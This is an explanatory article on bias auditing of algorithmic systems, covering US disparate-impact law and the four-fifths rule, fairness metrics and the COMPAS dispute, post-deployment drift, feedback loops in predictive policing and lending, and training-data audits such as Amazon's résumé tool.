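# Continuous bias auditing of AI agents and their training data

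## What a bias audit measures: the rules and formulas in use by 2017

A bias audit measures whether a system's decisions, or the outcomes that follow from them, differ between groups of people. The system may be a written test, a credit score, a program that ranks job applicants, or an AI agent, which is a language model that takes actions such as requesting documents or deciding a case rather than only answering questions. The audit usually compares protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Employers, lenders and their software vendors commission audits, and regulators, journalists and academics carry out their own.

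For a long time, most of these audits were done only once. An auditor computed a few rates for one version of a system and one body of data, then wrote a report. Continuous bias auditing means measuring a system repeatedly, or without a break, while people are using it. The case for it has grown stronger as systems change faster, since a vendor can replace the model behind a hiring tool overnight and this year's applicants may differ from last year's. Most of the quantities auditors track predate continuous auditing. Some come from American employment law of the 1970s, and another comes from economists' field experiments. By 2017, statisticians and computer scientists had added the rest and proved that several of them conflict.

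### Treatment and impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, for example by refusing to interview women. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended.

The idea of disparate impact comes from a dispute at a power station in North Carolina. According to Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, a case summary for law students, Duke Power openly kept Black employees out of every department except labor, where the best-paid worker earned less than the worst-paid worker anywhere else. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for the better-paid departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 then banned discrimination in employment, which ended the open exclusion,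 but the company still demanded a diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests. Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued.

The company applied the diploma and test requirements to everyone, but it did not design them to measure whether someone could learn a particular job, according to the official summary of the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). The Court ruled unanimously for the employees. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that employers could use such tests only if "they are demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance," a passage quoted in Martin's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. According to the political scientist Myers, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, a court presumes that a diploma rule is unlawful if it disqualifies a larger percentage of Black applicants than of white ones.

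An employer can rebut that presumption. Congress wrote the steps into Title VII in 1991, and National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes them. The plaintiff first shows that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the selection procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

A bias audit normally covers only the plaintiff's half of the case. It measures the disparity but doesn't show whether the employer has a good reason for it. Showing that requires evidence linking test scores to performance at work, so a large disparity in an audit doesn't by itself establish unlawful discrimination. A small disparity doesn't rule out disparate treatment either, because an employer who rejects some women for being women can still end up with balanced totals.

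### The four-fifths rule

*Griggs* gave employers no number to aim for. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, supplied one on August 25, 1978, together with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. It appears in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), which lawyers call the Uniform Guidelines.

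The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the guidelines that the EEOC (1978) and its partners adopted, the enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence. Auditors still use this threshold, although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has declared the guidelines' reading of Title VII unconstitutional and the EEOC plans to rescind them.

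Suppose a screening tool passes 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, exactly at the threshold, so the tool satisfies the rule. One more woman passing would raise the ratio to 0.83, while one fewer would lower it to 0.77 and the tool would fail the rule.

A significance test deals with a different matter, which is how easily chance could have produced the gap. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, roughly the amount by which the gap would vary from sample to sample if both groups really had the same chance of passing. The overall pass rate here is 27%, so with 100 applicants per group

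z = (0.30 − 0.24) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.06 / 0.063 ≈ 0.96.

By convention, a gap counts as significant when z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens by chance one time in twenty. A z of 0.96 or more in either direction happens by chance about one time in three, so an auditor learns very little from these figures. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same two rates, the standard error falls to 0.020 and z rises to about 3.0, which would happen by chance in roughly one audit in 400. The gap becomes significant at about 420 applicants per group.

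The effect size, six percentage points or a ratio of 0.80, is the same in the small and large samples, and only the strength of the evidence differs. Conversely, a very large sample can make a small difference statistically significant. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply and the tool passes 30% of the men and 29.5% of the women, z is about 2.4, which is significant, but the impact ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the difference important. Readers therefore need both the impact ratio and the result of the significance test.

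The officials who drafted the Guidelines knew this and allowed exceptions in both directions. A difference smaller than the rule requires can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's own conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere.

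The impact ratio has other weaknesses that are harder to guard against. It depends on whether the auditor counts the people who pass or the people who are rejected. A tool that passes 96% of men and 90% of women has a comfortable impact ratio of 0.94, yet it rejects women two and a half times as often as men. The ratio also doesn't account for who applied. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024), a paper from an auditing firm and two universities, gives the example of an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but 50 of the 51 people hired are men.

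Under the "bottom line" provision of the Guidelines, the agencies will not usually examine the components of a selection process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. If a software screen is followed by interviews, a skewed screen could therefore escape attention as long as the interviewers made up the difference. The provision was a choice about where agencies should focus enforcement, but an audit of the software needs to measure the screen separately, because another employer may buy the same screen and follow it with different interviews.

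### Matched applications

Selection rates come from real applicants, who differ in ways an auditor cannot see. A firm that calls back fewer Black applicants can reply that they were less qualified in some way the data don't show. A correspondence audit avoids this problem by using invented applicants. Researchers send matched applications that differ only in a cue to group membership, usually a name.

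Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for jobs in person. Critics objected that employers never see two people as exactly alike, and that knowing the study's purpose might change how the actors behaved. Invented résumés avoid both problems and cost far less. In the best-known American study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 of them in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago.

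They built the résumés from real ones posted online, swapping schools and employers between the two cities so that no real job seeker was recognisable. They sorted these résumés into a stronger and a weaker set. For most advertisements they sent two from each set, and in each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively white one. The names came from Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979. To check the names, the researchers asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the birth records but not to the people surveyed.

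Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. Under the 1978 rule, the impact ratio is 0.67, and the z-score is about 4.1. Names were assigned at random, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. A better résumé also helped applicants with white names more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5% to 10.8%, while the rate for African-American names rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

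Because callbacks are rare, a study with these rates needs about 555 résumés per group before the gap passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 100 per group, z would have been about 0.8, and the researchers might have concluded that nothing was wrong. For the same reason, the study provides evidence about employers in general but almost none about any single one. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks, and four résumés are far too few to show that a particular firm discriminates.

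The employers may have reacted to social class as well as race, since a name can signal both. It signals race only if the reader notices it and reads it as intended. Among Massachusetts girls with the African-American names in the study, 61% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 92% of girls with the white names. That gap is more than twice the gap between Black and white girls in the state as a whole, so the chosen names exaggerated the difference in background.

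Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were reacting to class rather than race. If they were, names associated with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks among both the African-American and the white names. Instead, the correlation was negative in all four combinations of race and sex. They also found no sign that employers were merely put off by unfamiliar names. The negative correlations count against the class explanation, but not decisively, because each category had only eight or nine names and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Race remains the most likely explanation of the result, but the experimenters varied names rather than race itself.

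A name also cannot represent everyone in a group. Many African-Americans do not have distinctively African-American names, and the paper warns that its results do not represent the average African-American applicant. The study measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, and only for jobs advertised in newspapers. A correspondence audit gives strong evidence of disparate treatment at one step of a process, but it does not estimate how real applicants, with their own qualifications and ways of finding work, fare in the end.

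### Fairness as a formula

By the mid-2010s, researchers were studying algorithms that score people, which made it harder to decide what an audit should compare. These algorithms make predictions that can be wrong, so an auditor could compare how often the system makes mistakes about each group instead of how often each group gets the favourable decision.

Let D be the decision, with D = 1 if it is favourable. Let Y be the true outcome, with Y = 1 if the person would do the job well or repay the loan. Let A be the person's group, a or b, and let S be the score the decision is based on. The vertical bar means "among people for whom".

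Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

This is the four-fifths rule with the tolerance taken out. Equal opportunity requires that people who deserve the favourable decision get it equally often in both groups, which makes the true-positive rates equal:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who do not deserve it, so that false-positive rates match as well:

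P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

Calibration starts from the score. People with the same score should have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s.

Predictive parity applies the idea of calibration to the decision. It requires the positive predictive value (PPV), P(Y = 1 | D = 1), to be equal across groups. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose everyone above the cut-off has either a 60% or a 90% chance of the outcome, and the score is correct for both groups. If four-fifths of the selected people in group a are at the 90% level, but only one-fifth of those in group b are, the PPV is 84% for group a and 66% for group b.

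Auditors also use conditional versions of these measures. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain that if one group is poorer on average, requiring equal loan approval rates overall may be too strict, but the rates should still match among people of similar means. The auditor's choice of which characteristics to hold fixed matters a great deal, since income may itself reflect past discrimination.

In practice, the measures differ mainly in the data they require. Demographic parity needs only the decisions and each person's group. Equal opportunity, equalized odds, calibration and predictive parity all need the true outcome, which arrives late or never. A lender learns after some years whether its borrowers repaid, but never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have. It can therefore estimate the PPV of its approvals, but it cannot estimate the true-positive rate without assumptions,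 because its records don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assume that data from a system in operation typically contain neither the true outcome nor the applicants' protected traits. Without those traits, an auditor cannot compute even demographic parity directly.

### The COMPAS dispute

The choice between these measures became a public dispute in 2016. Courts in several parts of the United States were using scores to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. One was COMPAS, a 1-to-10 score from the company Northpointe. ProPublica reporters obtained scores for people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, checked who had reoffended within two years, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

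In Chouldechova's account, the evidence was a difference in error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high-risk, and Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Academics led by Anthony Flores made a similar defence based on calibration.

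Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that both sides had their facts right. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off, including the higher one that ProPublica's critics preferred. She then showed that this combination was unavoidable.

The proof takes a few lines of counting. In this setting the "positive" label is the unfavourable one, high risk. Take a group of N people in which a share p goes on to reoffend; p is the base rate. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low risk, so the number of correct high-risk labels is Np(1 − FNR). The PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, which means that for each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two expressions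 gives the number of people wrongly labelled high risk. The false-positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This is an identity, so it holds for any yes-or-no classifier, whatever data went into it. If PPV and FNR are equal for two groups but the base rate p differs, the false-positive rates must differ. For example, two groups of 1,000 people could both have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

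| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

People in group a who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in group b, although the label is equally reliable and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

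Designers can equalize the false-positive rates, but only by making another measure unequal. If they set the rate at 30% in both groups and keep the FNR at 0.3, 210 of the 420 high-risk labels in group b are wrong. A high-risk label then means a 50% chance of reoffending in group b, compared with 70% in group a. If they instead keep the PPV at 0.7 and lower group a's false-positive rate to 13%, the score misses 70% of the reoffenders in group a. The conflict disappears only when the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

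In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, the identity shows that this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which raised the ratio further. Chouldechova notes that other researchers, including Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, reached a parallel result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

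The identity implies that no algorithm, short of perfect prediction, could have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria on these data. This does not settle whether COMPAS was fair. The base rates come from records, and if the police catch one group more often for the same conduct, the records overstate the difference in behaviour, which distorts every measure that relies on Y.

An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice, and the best defence is based on how the decision affects people. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. The average penalty for harmless people then differs between the two groups by the difference in false-positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. With the rates in the table and sentences of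 one or three years, harmless members of group a would serve about four months longer on average. Someone who cares about that harm should audit error rates. But some officials use risk scores to decide who receives extra support. A high-risk label may then be a benefit, and the concern is for people who need support but aren't labelled high-risk.

In hiring, nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed, so selection rates may be the only measure available. That is a good reason to use them, as New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools does, but a good impact ratio doesn't show that a tool is equally accurate for everyone.

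### One reading or many

Besides choosing a measure, an auditor has to decide what to examine. An audit of data checks who is missing from the examples a system learned from and whether past decisions have influenced the labels. An audit of decisions examines how the system treats people, as the four-fifths rule and the correspondence audit do. An audit of outcomes examines what job, loan or sentence those people end up with.

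An audit can reach different results depending on whether it examines the training data, the model's decisions or the final outcomes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine a company so known for not hiring women that only very strong female candidates apply. The company notices and equalises its acceptance rates. A model trained on its records then applies a higher standard to women than to men, but its selection rates look balanced, so an audit of decisions alone would miss the bias. Comparing the training data with the wider population would reveal a problem. A recruiter or a judge may also override the software's recommendations, so fair recommendations can still lead to unfair results, or the reverse.

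The last choice is when to measure. A point-in-time audit covers one version of a system on one body of data. ProPublica's analysis and the résumé experiment, which ran from July 2001 to May 2002, were both point-in-time audits. A continuous audit measures a system in use, either repeatedly or without interruption, and differs from a dashboard in having a rule for when a disparity triggers action.

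The 1978 Guidelines already go partway towards continuous measurement. Employers must keep records of how their selection procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group. If a group is underrepresented in an employer's workforce, the agencies may hold missing records against that employer. Employers may use even a validated test only until it is due for a review of whether it is still current.

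The drafters, though, had in mind a test that stays the same between reviews. If 100 men and 100 women apply each month through the earlier example's tool, which passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the gap in any single month is indistinguishable from chance. If the rates hold, the pooled results become statistically significant in the fifth month. But if the vendor replaces the model at the end of the second month, the five months of records describe two different systems, one with 200 applicants per group and the other with 300. Neither set is large enough on its own to make the gap statistically significant.

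## Why disparities change after deployment: research from 2016

A disparity can change after an audit even if the vendor does not change the model. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish changes that come from outside a system from changes caused by its own past decisions. Auditors need finer categories because the remedies differ. The people who apply may change. The vendor may retrain or replace the model. The organisation that uses it may move the cut-off score, or its staff may start treating the recommendations differently. The decisions may also alter the data that the next version learns from. Only a new model or a new cut-off will show up in the software's change log.

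### Falling ratios without a new model

Suppose a screening tool passes 50% of applicants who hold a trade certificate and 20% of those who don't, regardless of sex. In the year of the audit, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The employer then runs a recruitment campaign aimed at women, and the next year 1,500 more women apply, none with a certificate.

| | Men, both years | Women, audit year | Women, next year |
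|---|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| Without a certificate | 400 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Pass the screen | 380 | 350 | 650 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 35% | 26% |
| Impact ratio | | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The model and the cut-off are the same, and a woman with a certificate is as likely to pass as before. But the impact ratio drops from 0.92 to 0.68, well below the four-fifths threshold, even though almost twice as many women pass. An auditor who also tracks the pass rates of people with and without certificates will see that the tool hasn't changed. The employer may still have a problem, because if the certificate has little to do with the job, the campaign has exposed a barrier that the first audit missed.

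Disparities in credit scoring can also change over time. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that the gap in approval rates between racial groups ranged from about one to three percentage points across test years, although the model's design stayed the same. The gap in true-positive rates ranged from one to eight points. The swings were largest in 2020 and 2021, but the researchers had simulated recession conditions for those years, so the figures are better evidence of how disparities can change than of how much they change.

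Moving the cut-off can widen a disparity substantially, so an audit at one cut-off is a very poor guide to the disparity at another. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and group b's average is half a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that passes 84% of group a passes 69% of group b, so the ratio of pass rates is 0.82. If the employer has fewer vacancies the next year and raises the cut-off until 16% of group a pass, only 6.7% of group b will pass, and the ratio will fall to 0.42.

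Staff may also begin to override the tool more often. Suppose a tool recommends 30% of men and 30% of women, and managers at first interview everyone it recommends. A year later, they turn down a quarter of the women it recommends but none of the men. The impact ratio for interviews is now 0.75, but an audit of the tool alone would still give a ratio of 1.

Users may also react to a system in ways that widen a disparity. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants, which understand native speakers of English better than other users. If dissatisfied non-native speakers stop using the product, the dataset will contain even fewer of their voices, and the next version may serve them even worse.

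### Patrols that create their own evidence

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) was an influential early study of such a feedback loop in policing, where police learn about more crime in the places they patrol. It examined PredPol, a commercial program that forecast where crime would occur from the type, place and time of past crimes. Lum and Isaac ran the program's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of Oakland.

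The algorithm chose areas for extra patrols on every day of 2011. Black residents would have come under these patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents, even though drug use was about the same in both groups according to the survey. That disparity came from the skewed records alone. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by raising the number of crimes observed in each chosen location by 20% and including the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

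The 20% was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol replied to its critics that its algorithm used no data on race. The Oakland run didn't either, and location was enough to produce the disparity. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum answered that the study had used a version of Oakland's crime reports (*FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the research group that published a summary of the work). The study is weaker in assuming that people commit drug crimes where they live, an assumption HRDAG acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*.

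In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out mathematically when such loops occur. In their model, one officer covers two districts, and the goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. An urn contains balls of two colours, one colour per district. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and send the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour, so the mix of balls both records the crimes found and sets each district's chance of being patrolled.

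Even if the two districts have identical crime rates, the share of A-coloured balls need not settle at one-half. Its long-run value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 and 40, the split usually ends within about five points of 60%. The police never discover that the districts are alike, because they collect most of their evidence in the district they already patrol more.

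If the crime rates differ even slightly, the urn behaves worse. Write n for the current number of balls of each colour and λ for the chance that a visit turns up a crime. The next new ball belongs to district B with probability

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

In an urn model of predictive policing, each ball is a crime record from area A or B, and the mix of balls determines where police patrol. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts evenly split, B gets 52.4% of new balls, which is also its true share of crime. But once B has 52.4% of the balls in the urn, it gets 54.8% of the new ones. The odds that the next record comes from B are always 1.1 times B's current odds in the urn, so its share keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share ends at 100%, which leaves A with no patrols despite its 10% crime rate.

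The proof concerns the very long run. With rates this close and an even start, the total number of records would have to grow about 17 billionfold, on the average path, before B got 90% of the patrols. In practice, luck and the starting records would matter far more. The process speeds up when the rates are further apart or the system discards old data. In the team's Oakland simulations, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The busiest district had 56.7% of the combined drug crime in the two busiest districts, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged on sending every patrol there.

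Crimes that residents report weaken the effect, since people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the model's formula gives the busiest district about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. This error is much smaller, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. When the researchers tested PredPol itself, the loop persisted even with many reported crimes.

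The correction is to discard some of what officers discover. If patrols go to district A 90% of the time and district B 10% of the time, the police discard each discovery from A with a probability of 90% and each discovery from B with a probability of 10%. District A then adds records at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A and district B at 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B, where λ_A and λ_B are their crime rates. Both crime rates are multiplied by the same number, so the new records reflect the difference in crime rather than in patrols. In simulation, the corrected urns converged on the true shares of crime. PredPol's forecasts were still noisy after the correction, but they fluctuated around the right values.

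With equal crime rates and a 90–10 split, the method discards 82% of discoveries. A less wasteful version from survey statistics keeps every record but gives less weight to those from heavily patrolled places. Both versions correct only for where officers go, so if officers record more offences in one district for the same conduct, that bias stays in the data. A monitor that compared forecasts with arrests wouldn't detect this bias, because patrols make arrests where the forecasts send them.

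### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lenders and employers face another form of this difficulty, which researchers call selective labels, because their decisions determine whose outcomes anyone observes. Ensign and colleagues note that hiring algorithms receive feedback only on people who get the job, and that records of reoffending cover only released prisoners.

The missing outcomes can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group a and 400 of 1,000 in group b, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. The positive predictive value is then 90% for both. The true-positive rate is the share approved among all those who would repay, so it also depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If a quarter of those rejected in each group would have repaid, the rate is 84% for group a and 71% for group b. If half of those rejected in group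 a would have repaid, but only 5% in group b, the rates are 73% and 92%, and group a is at a disadvantage instead. The lender's records alone are consistent with both cases, and with any rate for group b between 37.5% and 100%.

Missing outcomes also make comparisons over time misleading. When a lender raises its cut-off, it no longer sees whether the riskiest applicants it used to approve would have repaid. The repayment rate among the remaining borrowers rises, even though the model's predictions are no better. A lender willing to absorb the extra defaults can fill the gap by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, but a court could not reasonably release dangerous defendants at random for an audit.

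### Equal lending and falling credit scores

Some decisions change the people they concern. For example, a borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses this effect to examine whether fairness rules help the groups they are supposed to protect.

In their model, a bank sets a cut-off for each group. Let π_j(x) be the share of group j with credit score x, let τ_j(x) be the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score, and let Δ(x) be the average change in score for a person who gets a loan. The group's mean score then changes by

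Δμ_j = Σ π_j(x) τ_j(x) Δ(x), summed over all scores x.

In the researchers' simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A person with an 85% chance of repaying gains about 41 points on average, while someone with a 60% chance loses 15. Borrowers break even at a two-thirds chance of repaying. The bank's threshold is higher because a default might cost it four times what it earns from a good loan, in which case it needs at least an 80% chance of repayment to avoid losing money on average. A bank that cares only about profit will then lend only to people whose scores are expected to rise, so it cannot lower the group's mean score on average.

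Demographic parity can remove that protection. The bank has to lend to both groups at the same rate, and if the disadvantaged group is small, the cheapest way to comply is usually to lend more to that group rather than less to everyone else. The extra loans go to people with lower scores. Each loan to someone below the two-thirds mark reduces the group's average gain, and enough of these loans will lower its mean score.

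Liu and colleagues show that this happens when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population and its mean score would fall if the bank lent to it at the rate that would maximise profit from the other group. Equal opportunity, which equalises true-positive rates, is neither always better nor always worse. It can cause the same harm, but it can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

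The researchers tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times the profit and everything else stayed the same, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule caused harm.

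The scores were real, but the gains and losses of points were assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending. It also treats a rejection as harmless. *FairSense* (2025), a study of long-term fairness, describes rejected applicants who apply elsewhere and lose points with each credit check, so a lender can satisfy demographic parity at launch and still widen the gap between the groups. Liu and colleagues also note that if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group will repay, it lends that group too little to begin with, and a fairness rule that makes it lend more is less likely to do harm.

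They suggest that a bank could instead limit how much profit it will give up and, within that limit, choose the lending rate that raises the group's scores the most. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) later built limits on delayed effects into the training of a classifier. To target outcomes directly, a bank needs a reliable estimate of how a loan affects the borrower, which is much harder to obtain than an approval rate. But an auditor who checks only approval rates could record a perfect impact ratio every quarter while defaults lower one group's scores.

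### Ten years of surgical predictions

Hospitals usually learn how a patient fared after an operation regardless of what a model predicted, so they can measure error rates more completely than lenders can. Medical researchers use the term "fairness drift", which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as a model's performance changing differently across groups of patients.

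In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied how disparities in model performance changed over time, using 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained three random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on the 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by sex and for Black and white patients. Because they used historical records, the predictions could not affect anyone's care.

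They also tested a second version of each model. Whenever a drift detector showed that the model's predicted risks had become less reliable for patients as a whole, the researchers used a statistical procedure to decide whether and how to recalibrate it. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without rebuilding the model. At the start, the models classified women more accurately than men, by 12.5 percentage points for deaths, 9.6 for readmissions and 9.0 for pneumonia. All three gaps grew in the models that the researchers left unchanged, and recalibration had mixed results.

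| Model | Recalibrations, 2014–2023 | Effect on the growing accuracy gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Slowed its growth, but did not restore the original gap |
| Readmission | 6 | Brought it back close to the original gap |
| Pneumonia | 4 | No detectable effect |

The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap that had emerged between them.

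A gap between groups sometimes shrank because one group's results got worse. The original pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration helped men more and brought the gap back. In the same original model, the accuracy gap between the sexes was widening, so fairness would have appeared to improve or decline depending on which measure was monitored. A monitor needs to record each group's own results as well as the difference between them.

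Davis and colleagues think men probably benefited more because they accounted for 1,580,989 of the cases and women for only 158,677, so an update designed for the best overall result will mostly suit men. The share of cases involving women also rose over time, from 7.6% to 11.5%. The study doesn't isolate the cause of the drift, and some of the smaller trends may be due to chance because it tested many without correcting for the number of comparisons. It still shows that a hospital can repair a model's overall performance while leaving a group's disadvantage in place or even increasing it.

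Full retraining doesn't always remove a disparity either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examined a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. When the researchers applied it to veterans, among whom prolonged use was more common, the differences in performance between subgroups grew, and they persisted after retraining.

The data a hospital retrains on also matters. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 diabetes patients under 20 to predict weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared four policies: retraining on all past data, on a random sample of it, on the latest period only, or not at all. They checked for disparities by the patient's sex and age and by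 the caregiver's income and education.

Retraining on only the latest period consistently widened the gaps in both selection rates and true-positive rates. Using all past data, or the random sample, kept the gaps smaller and steadier. The amount of data can't fully explain this difference. The latest period held about 20 patients on average (496 patients over 24 periods), but the random sample contained about as many weekly records as an average period. The sample drew on patients from every earlier period, and that variety may have protected the smaller groups. Never retraining generally gave less accurate predictions than using all past data or the random sample, although it was not the worst policy in every dataset and period.

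## Auditing training data for the sources of discrimination, from 2018

Retraining can reproduce an old disparity or create a new one, so an auditor looking for the source of a disparity has to examine the data as well as the decisions. A label is the answer a model learns to predict, such as "hired" or "repaid". Auditors look for missing groups, labels that record past discrimination, and harmless-looking features that reveal a protected trait. They also check whether the people who labelled the examples judged groups differently. Three cases that became public in 2018 and 2019 are still useful illustrations, partly because they call for different remedies.

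### Amazon's résumé tool and the test for proxies

According to the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), Amazon began building programs in 2014 that gave job candidates one to five stars. A team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that included the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club.

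Amazon edited the programs to ignore those terms, but other terms could still have the same effect. One person told Reuters that the tool favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Reuters based its account on five unnamed people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

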